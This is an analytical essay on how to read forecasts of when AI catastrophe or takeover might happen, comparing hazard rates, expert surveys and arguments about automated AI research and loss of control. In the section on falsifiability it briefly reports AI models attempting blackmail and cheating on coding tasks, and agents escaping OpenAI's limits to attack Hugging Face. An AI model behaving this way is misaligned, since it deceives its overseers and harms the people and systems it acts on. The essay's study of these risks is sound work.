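Ana's probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 60% × 10% = 6%, and Ben's is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. By the end of 2050, hers is 16% and his is 6%. By the end of 2100, both are 18%. If a journalist asked only about 2100, Ana and Ben would seem to agree, although Ana puts the risk over the next four years 12 times as high as Ben does. Converting their shared 18% into a constant hazard would give a 1.1% chance by the end of 2030, which is far below Ana's 6% and about twice Ben's 0.5%.

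The overall hazard rises even if the rate is constant within each stage. Hospital statisticians meet the same structure in patients who must catch an infection before they can die of it. *Basic parametric analysis for a multi-state model in hospital epidemiology* gives exact formulas for chains of events like this. If dangerous AI arrives at a constant rate λ, and catastrophe then follows at a constant rate μ, they simplify to:

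P(catastrophe by T) = 1 − e^(−λT) − [λ/(μ − λ)] × (e^(−λT) − e^(−μT))

With λ at 10% a year and μ at 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 15.5% within ten years but only 0.24% in the first year. If no catastrophe has happened by the start of the tenth year, the chance of one in that year is 2.7%. A constant hazard with the same ten-year total would make that chance 1.7% in every year.

Splitting a forecast also shows what would change the forecaster's mind. Two forecasters could both give a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2030, one from a 60% chance that dangerous AI arrives by then and a 10% chance that it causes catastrophe if it does, the other from a 10% chance of arrival and a 60% chance of catastrophe. If dangerous AI arrived tomorrow, the first would raise their forecast to around 10% and the second to around 60%.

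Christiano's November figures can be split in the same way. He gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and well over a 10% chance of a takeover in that time. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and both figures rest on roughly the same conditions, they imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence, once built, takes over before the year is out. That is a high chance for a short period, since superintelligence might not arrive until autumn.

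Real forecasters disagree a lot about the first stage. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If a catastrophe by then required such an explosion, and they agreed about everything that followed it, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk would be more than two and a half times Erdil's.

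The arrival forecast also has to be about the right kind of AI. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that headlines should give the year by which there is a 10% chance of AGI instead of the median year, because a 10% chance of something that could kill everyone is already an emergency. With a constant hazard, the 10% date is only about a seventh as far away as the 50% date, so if the median is 2061, the headline would give about 2032. A commenter objected that one of the forecasts behind Colbourn's dates was for a system that could pass a Turing test, a school maths exam and a language test and play an old video game, none of which would make it dangerous. Colbourn answered that such a system could automate AI research and so lead to superintelligence. The commenter replied that the forecast didn't test for that, and that people worried about automated AI research should forecast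 it directly. The commenter is right at least about the formula, because using the arrival date of a harmless AI would make the catastrophe look too close.

### Fixed dates and rolling windows

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 5.6% a year. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard rule for updating the forecast after two years without a catastrophe, which is to divide the chance of surviving to the deadline by the chance of surviving until now. The chance of surviving all four years was 80% and the chance of surviving the first two was 89.4%. The chance of surviving the remaining two is therefore 0.800 / 0.894, or 89.4%, so the forecast should now be 10.6%.

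If the forecaster still says "20% by the end of 2030", the implied hazard has doubled to 11.2% a year. There may be good reasons for the increase, but it is a change of mind that the forecaster should explain.

If the hazard is constant, the forecaster can repeat "20% in the next four years" in January 2029 without contradiction, because the forecast then runs to the end of 2032. But someone who expects to keep repeating it for 20 years is committed to a 67% chance of catastrophe over that period, because 20 years contains five four-year windows at 20% each.

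The fall to 10.6% depends on the hazard being constant. In Gan's scenario, a forecaster who starts at 75% and gets through 15 quiet months should still say 65% for the last three, because most of the danger is still to come. With a constant hazard the figure would be 21%. A forecast that barely falls is therefore suspicious only if the forecaster had not said beforehand that the danger would come late. (A forecaster who is unsure how high the hazard is should also learn something from the quiet years, which would push the estimate down.)

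### Checks on anyone's numbers

Anyone can apply the following checks before a forecast's deadline. They can catch contradictions but can't show that a forecast is right, since a person who gives 0% for every date passes them all.

- The chance by 2050 can't be below the chance by 2030, if the event and the conditions are the same.
- The chance between two dates has to be believable too. Someone who says 10% by 2030 and 11% by 2100 is giving about a 1.1% chance to the 70 years after 2030, assuming we reach them. That is consistent only if they think the danger will soon be nearly over.
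- A short window and a long one together imply a trend. Christiano's September figures were 4% for one year and 15% for three. A steady 4% a year would reach only 11.5%, so he must have expected about 5.9% in each of the second and third years.
- If a catastrophe requires a certain kind of AI, its chance by any date can't exceed the chance that such AI exists by then.
- A fixed-date forecast should fall after a quiet period, unless the forecaster expected the danger late or has learned something alarming.

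None of these checks works on figures with different conditions. Christiano gave 10% for one year and 50% for three, but EconoTimes rightly warned that the second figure is conditional. Someone who combined them anyway would calculate that the risk rises from 10% in the first year to 25% in each of the next two, an increase Christiano never predicted.

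## What surveys and forecasting panels say about when

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has twice asked people to estimate the chance of the same AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Their answers convert directly into yearly rates. Most other surveys ask about a smaller or broader disaster, or set no deadline, so their figures can be 20 times as high even if respondents are no more worried.

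### One catastrophe at three dates

The institute's older project is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and the rest were experts. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, so the organisers graded the long-range questions by "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

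A catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. The 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts who answered stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same 10% threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts for two futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The tenth wave, in June and July, covered benefits such as longer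 lives and is reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

The table below gives the median answers and the average hazard rates they imply. The first hazard column covers the period from the close of each survey to the end of 2030.

| Who answered | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
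|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In 2022 both groups put the lowest annual risk in the years up to 2030, and the AI experts' figure then rose almost sixfold. But in the rapid scenario, the annual risk is already 0.22% before 2030 and stays near that level until 2050. The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk about five times. That is right for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 is 12.5 times as high. All four annual rates fall after 2050.

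Even 0.22% a year is low compared with the risk estimates in the news. Christiano's September estimate of a 15% chance of losing control within three years works out to 5.4% a year, about 25 times as high. However, people could lose control without a tenth of them dying.

The tournament's organisers also asked about extinction, which they defined as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts' were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The experts' extinction figure was about 6% of their catastrophe figure for 2030 but 25% of it for 2100, so they seem to have thought that a later AI catastrophe was more likely to cause extinction than an early one. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about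 five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

### The median is nobody's curve

The hazard columns treat each row as if one person had given all three numbers. But a median is only the middle answer at one date, and the person in the middle for 2030 may be nowhere near it for 2100. Here is an invented panel of three:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1% | 2% | 3% |
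| Dev | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Ewa | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Median | 1% | 3% | 9% |

Going by the medians, two thirds of the danger before 2100 comes after 2050, but Carla and Dev both think most of it comes before 2050. The rates in the larger table could mislead in the same way, and only the individual answers would show whether they do.

Forecasters disagree widely. In the tournament, the estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts on LEAP's other questions to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

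### What the forecasters assumed about progress

Anyone who wants a single figure from LEAP has to decide how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. (Strictly, the experts predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best description of 2030, which isn't quite the same as a probability.) If the moderate scenario is at least as dangerous as the slow one and no more dangerous than the rapid one, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2050 lies between these two sums:

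28% × 1% + 49% × 1% + 23% × 5% = 1.9%

28% × 1% + 49% × 5% + 23% × 5% = 3.9%

The same method gives 0.3% to 0.7% by 2030 and 3.8% to 7.8% by 2100. These figures are rough because they combine average weights with median risks, and the experts gave the weights in an earlier wave. In 2022, AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030, over a period nearly twice as long, and 12% by 2100. LEAP's experts therefore seem to see more danger per year in the near term and less over the century. LEAP's panel is a different and broader group, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

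The weights on rapid progress may also be too low. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026.

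But even someone certain of the rapid scenario would put the overall risk at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if they kept the panel's other numbers. To reach a higher estimate, they would have to disagree with the panel about how dangerous such AI is.

LEAP's expected date for AGI helps explain its low figures for 2030. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question described AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median year is 2050. The institute's headline gives this as the median forecast, leaving out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that included,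 the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

An earlier arrival date would not have brought the tournament's two groups together. In a survey after it ended, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of about 20 AI experts rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. (The follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, so some of the rise could come from other disasters.)

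LEAP's experts also attributed a larger share of the total risk to AI when they assumed faster progress. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other threat that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the other threats were substantial on their own.

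### Lower thresholds, higher numbers

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions". That is about 4.8% a year, or 22 times the highest rate in the table above. A reader might conclude that experts had become far more frightened since LEAP's survey a few weeks earlier.

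*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the risks they knew about. On average, they gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Weapons and cyberattacks came next, at 21.0%.

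"Catastrophic" had a much wider meaning here than in the tournament or in LEAP. An outcome would count if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The severity scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* puts "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as an existential threat to humanity. Axios mentioned the deaths in its opening sentence and left out the financial losses.

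A million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of what LEAP requires. The financial threshold is lower still, in a sense. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without killing anyone. Much of that crime has nothing to do with AI, and the experts may not have added up losses over several years, but a prediction of $100 billion in damage is a long way from a prediction of mass death. (The scale also had a hole in it. The level below "catastrophic" stopped at $10 billion, so an expert who expected $50 billion in losses had nowhere to put them.)

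The 21.5% is also conditional on companies and governments taking no new measures against AI risks. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the experts' estimate fell to 12%. Their estimate for AI misalignment, the category closest to a takeover, fell by 8 points to 9%.

Eighteen of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them into a single figure, such as the 85% chance of at least one catastrophe that would follow if the 18 were independent and each exactly 10%. They never asked for a combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. If AI helped someone make a bioweapon, that could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

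LEAP shows how much the threshold matters, because the same panel also answered a question about a much smaller disaster. Its experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. By comparison, the panel gave at most a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030.

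The MIT figure still looks high next to LEAP's 16%. Both count a loss of $100 billion, but the MIT threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high, so one would expect the MIT probability to be the lower of the two. Some of the difference could come from harm to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's question left out. The MIT study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

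### Who was asked

Some of the highest estimates with a deadline come from people who work to prevent the disaster. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the guests. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median estimate for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. A 25% risk spread evenly over the period is a hazard of 0.38% a year, compared with 0.14% for LEAP's rapid scenario over the same decades.

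The summit's question didn't mention AI, although people often quote the answers as estimates of AI risk. One respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The question also included outcomes that LEAP's question leaves out. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Someone could answer 25% to the summit's question and 5% to LEAP's without contradicting themselves.

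The guests also expected AGI much sooner. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2033, 25 years before LEAP's, even though their definition included manual work. It required that machines could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted them. But the earlier date can't account for all of the difference in risk. LEAP's rapid scenario assumes very capable AI by 2030, and its experts still gave only 10% by 2100. Guests who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

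The invitation list probably matters more. People who think the danger is tiny rarely work on preventing it and are unlikely to attend a summit about it. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos promoting those ideas, and then reported what they thought. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one school of thought but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much. Either way, the survey gives the opinion of one part of the AI safety field.

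A broader group of AI researchers also seems worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the result includes no dates, so it can't be placed on a timeline.

### An undated 10% from 241 language models

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Kauk put the undated question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 0% and 70%. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

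The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because they were trained on much of the same text, probably including published surveys of experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned experts, forecasters or polls. Averaging the models' 10% with the researchers' answers would count some of the researchers twice.

Simple copying doesn't seem to explain two of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's best guess but raised the upper end of its stated range. Kauk leaves open whether either result reflects real knowledge of what the models can do. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones but weren't more pessimistic.

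The models' answer can't go in the table because the question had no deadline.

### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped that superforecasters and experts would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence carefully, but less so if they had been looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong.

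As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But the difference between the near and distant forecasts could be reasonable, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give a low probability for 2024 and a high one for 2100.

The reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics, but only weakly. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's answers, a fifth of the group, gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025.

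The two groups agreed more about where to direct resources. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who considers AI less dangerous than nuclear weapons may still think AI risk gets too little attention.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups were forecasting the same event with the same deadline, so neither the event nor the deadline can explain why one figure is more than 160 times the other.

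## Why experts disagree about the date

Two forecasters' estimates can differ by a factor of 160 even if they don't disagree enormously on any single question. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go a certain way, and each forecaster multiplies the four probabilities. A forecaster who gives each one 67% gets 20%, while one who gives each just under 19% gets 0.12%. They differ by a factor of about 3.6 on each question, which is not unusual among experts.

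Most disagreements about AI catastrophe concern one of these four steps:

1. When will very capable AI arrive?
2. How fast will it improve after that?
3. Can people keep it safe?
4. How far will society respond in time?

(Multiplying is a simplification. AI that improves slowly could still take over, so the second step changes the odds at the others more than it acts as a gate.)

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name three sources of disagreement about AGI: what current methods can achieve, how fast capability then grows, and how fast AI spreads through the economy. They attribute part of the disagreement to differing definitions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for "full automation of labor"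 it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### When AI can do AI research

The people who expect danger soonest mostly rely on the same loop as Christiano, AI that automates AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project defended that view in a November 2026 debate with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. He was correcting Patel, the host, who had introduced him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, but said it might take until 2028 or 2029.

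Erdil disagrees mainly about the second step. He doubts there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, until efficiency has risen by many orders of magnitude. Such a loop might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

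Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. A standard model uses one number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Once AIs do the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, even if humans cause no delays. Nobody has measured r for fully automated researchers, because none exist yet. They would also have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments, which should lower r.

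Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), from spring 2026, has evidence for both sides. Its author had just raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, partly because new models had beaten the author's expectations and AI agents had been shown completing very large software projects whose results a program can easily check. On two such projects, which would take people between three and 30 person-years, the author's own agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, with occasional nudges. The agents could write their own tests and, when they failed, try again as many times as needed.

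The same agents did much worse on a hard AI research task, where they made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They had few good ideas and chose badly among the ones they had. So the forecast depends on how much of AI research is like the software projects. The author thought that little of it was, but that fast engineers with mediocre judgment could still speed up the research a lot.

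Someone can take these weaknesses seriously and still expect superintelligence soon. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Shlegeris's 35%

In 2026, Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, put the unconditional chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, which is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of 4.3% a year.

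This is hard to reconcile with the "maybe 20%" he gave for a single year. That figure covers a broader event than takeover, but if all of it were for takeover, the 35% would leave a hazard of only about 2.3% a year for the other nine years. Either much of the 20% is for outcomes other than takeover, or he expects the danger to come early, or he became more worried between the two statements.

Early arrival alone can't explain the 35%. Even in their rapid scenario, LEAP's experts gave only a 5% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050. Part of the gap arises because the 35% is for a takeover, which might kill nobody. But Shlegeris mostly agrees with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive. For the average to be that high, at least 44% of takeovers would have to kill more than a tenth of people. Multiplying that by 35% gives at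 least a 15% chance of a takeover with deaths on that scale, three times LEAP's figure (although the deaths might come too slowly to meet LEAP's five-year rule). So Shlegeris must also be more pessimistic than LEAP's experts about the third step, keeping such AI safe.

The same colleague put the chance that extinction would follow a takeover within 300 years at around 25%. Multiplying this by Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction, which is much closer to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate than 35% is.

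### Hinton's dates

Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In May 2023, when he left Google, he told the New York Times that he no longer believed this, and that same week he posted a new estimate of five to 20 years, "without much confidence". Those estimates were for when AI would become smarter than people, but in December 2024 he also put a timeframe on catastrophe, telling BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He had previously said 10%.

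His 2026 statements are less precise about the time frame. In September he gave a figure of 10% with no date. In October he gave 10% to 20% "in the coming decades" and said that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the beings they were creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). By November he thought superintelligence was closer than expected, Field reports.

Hinton's date for superhuman AI has therefore moved by decades, while his probability of extinction within 30 years has hardly moved. The two could be consistent. If he already expected such AI well within 30 years, an earlier arrival adds little to the 30-year total and mainly brings the danger forward. But he has never published how his probability is spread over time, so nobody can tell whether he reasons this way or just keeps using a round number. A constant annual risk of 0.35% to 0.74% would add up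 to his 10% to 20% over 30 years.

Hinton says he isn't predicting anything specific. He compares the figure to a 10% chance that a bus will crash, which would be enough to keep you off it. This argument for caution works without a date, but a government needs one to decide whether to spend two years or 20 on safety research.

Newspapers sometimes add a date that Geoffrey Hinton did not give. *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026), in The News International, had a headline about whether AI could kill humans "within a decade", but the ten-year figure came from an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned.

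His reason for expecting danger belongs to the third step. An AI system can be dangerous without a malicious owner or any hatred of people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his argument that a system pursuing whatever goal it has been given may derive subgoals, one of which could be to get rid of people.

### A predictable outcome with no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will almost certainly die. They give no confident date for when someone will build it.

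Yudkowsky has long used chess to argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are hard. If an amateur plays a grandmaster, you can't predict the moves or how long the game will last, but you can predict who wins. Radioactive decay is a purer case. An atom with a half-life of ten years is almost certain to decay eventually, but it has a 10% chance of decaying within a year and a half and a 10% chance of lasting more than 33 years.

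A prediction like this can be sound if nearly every route leads to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can foresee the preferences training produces, but that almost any set of them would lead to human extinction. They argue that a superintelligence could use the Earth's matter and energy for nearly anything it wanted, and that very few of the things it might want include keeping humans alive.

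The argument also requires that the outcome not depend on the date, and it is weaker here. Waiting a year doesn't help an amateur beat a grandmaster, but 30 more years of studying AI may help engineers a lot. The prediction applies only to superintelligence built with methods like today's, so the later superintelligence arrives, the less likely the prediction is to apply. If it arrives in 2060, its makers may well use methods that don't resemble today's.

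Being unsure of the date doesn't excuse anyone from giving probabilities. If someone is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone soon after it arrives, any probability they give for its arrival by a certain year implies a probability of extinction by about that year. For example, hypothetical arrival probabilities of 30% by 2030, 60% by 2045 and 85% by 2100 imply extinction probabilities of about 29%, 57% and 81%. Several people at MIRI appear to put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80% if there is no global pause. They must then also believe something about timing, namely that superintelligence is at least 80% likely to arrive this century without a pause.

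### Is the prediction falsifiable?

The best-known attack on the book comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. (Erdil later debated Kokotajlo.) In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about any system weaker than a superintelligence. They ask for a theory that has correctly predicted something about existing models, rather than for a murderous superintelligence as evidence.

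Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of this sort in an online appendix, including a Claude model that tried blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". They say that their theory of "alien drives" predicted such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and recognisably human, since humans also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendliness is weak evidence about a system whose makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this is like suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office because a poisoner would bring cookies too.

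The comparison isn't quite fair. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about what other humans want, and because nobody selected this one out of thousands for looking trustworthy. But Barnett and colleagues are right that there is a problem if bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour barely counts against it, because studying today's models can then raise the estimate but hardly lower it.

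*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reprints the attack with objections added to the text, and other defenders reply more generally. One reply is that the charge applies to both sides. People who expect doom and people who expect a friendly superintelligence may predict the same things until a superintelligence exists, in which case neither side can refute the other beforehand. Another is that pessimists did make risky predictions against different opponents, such as those who said AI would never be general or would always be a tool rather than an agent. A third is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true.

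All three replies are right, but none justifies near-certainty. Calling the prediction unfalsifiable is also slightly wrong, because Yudkowsky and Soares would be proved wrong if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people could still correct it ten years later. But nobody can run this test before a superintelligence exists, and if they are right, nobody will survive it. Such a claim can deserve a substantial probability, but it is harder to see how it could deserve 95% without some correct predictions that people could check along the way.

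The underlying disagreement is about the second and third steps together. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a "before", when AI is too weak to kill us, and an "after", when it is strong enough to succeed, and that every safety method must work the first time in the "after". Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs are like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AIs spend years at that level, people can find problems and fix them, as they have with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the pace hardly matters, comparing hostile AIs to enslaved dragons that will "look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they mature, however slowly they grow up.

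The dragons show that a slow rise doesn't help if the danger stays hidden until the end. The evidence from real systems is mixed on whether it would. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues said that each generation of OpenAI's models had been easier to control than the last. In 2026, agents escaped the limits OpenAI had set and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack fits the middle period that Barnett and colleagues describe, since people noticed it and could respond. But it also makes it harder to assume that control improves with every version.

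### Institutions as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize the fourth step most. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

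In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan said that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that the world will change at the same speed. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety. The three researchers want people to speed up such processes where that is safe, and to do much more work on resilience, so that society can withstand accidents and attacks that nobody prevented.

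They also doubt one part of the first step, that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests of this use tasks with checkable answers, where progress has been very fast. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The Redwood trials showed a similar gap. The year's successes in mathematics also fit this pattern to some extent, because a computer can check a proof.

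One difficulty for this view is that a takeover might not have to wait for hospitals and regulators. If AI systems improve themselves inside an AI company, the rest of the economy could stay as slow as ever until the takeover. Christiano told Patel that humans might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Kapoor and colleagues think this argument wrongly assumes that superintelligence makes every bottleneck irrelevant, an error they say many AI company heads share with the industry's fiercest critics. But they haven't shown that the bottlenecks that slow a new medicine would also slow a hostile system acting without permission. To settle this, both sides would have to say which human institutions a takeover has to get past and how long each would delay it.

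Erdil is somewhere in between. His median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later than Kokotajlo's. But he agreed with Kokotajlo that 20% and 50% aren't very different, and that either way civilisation needs a plan it doesn't have.

### People who expect no catastrophe

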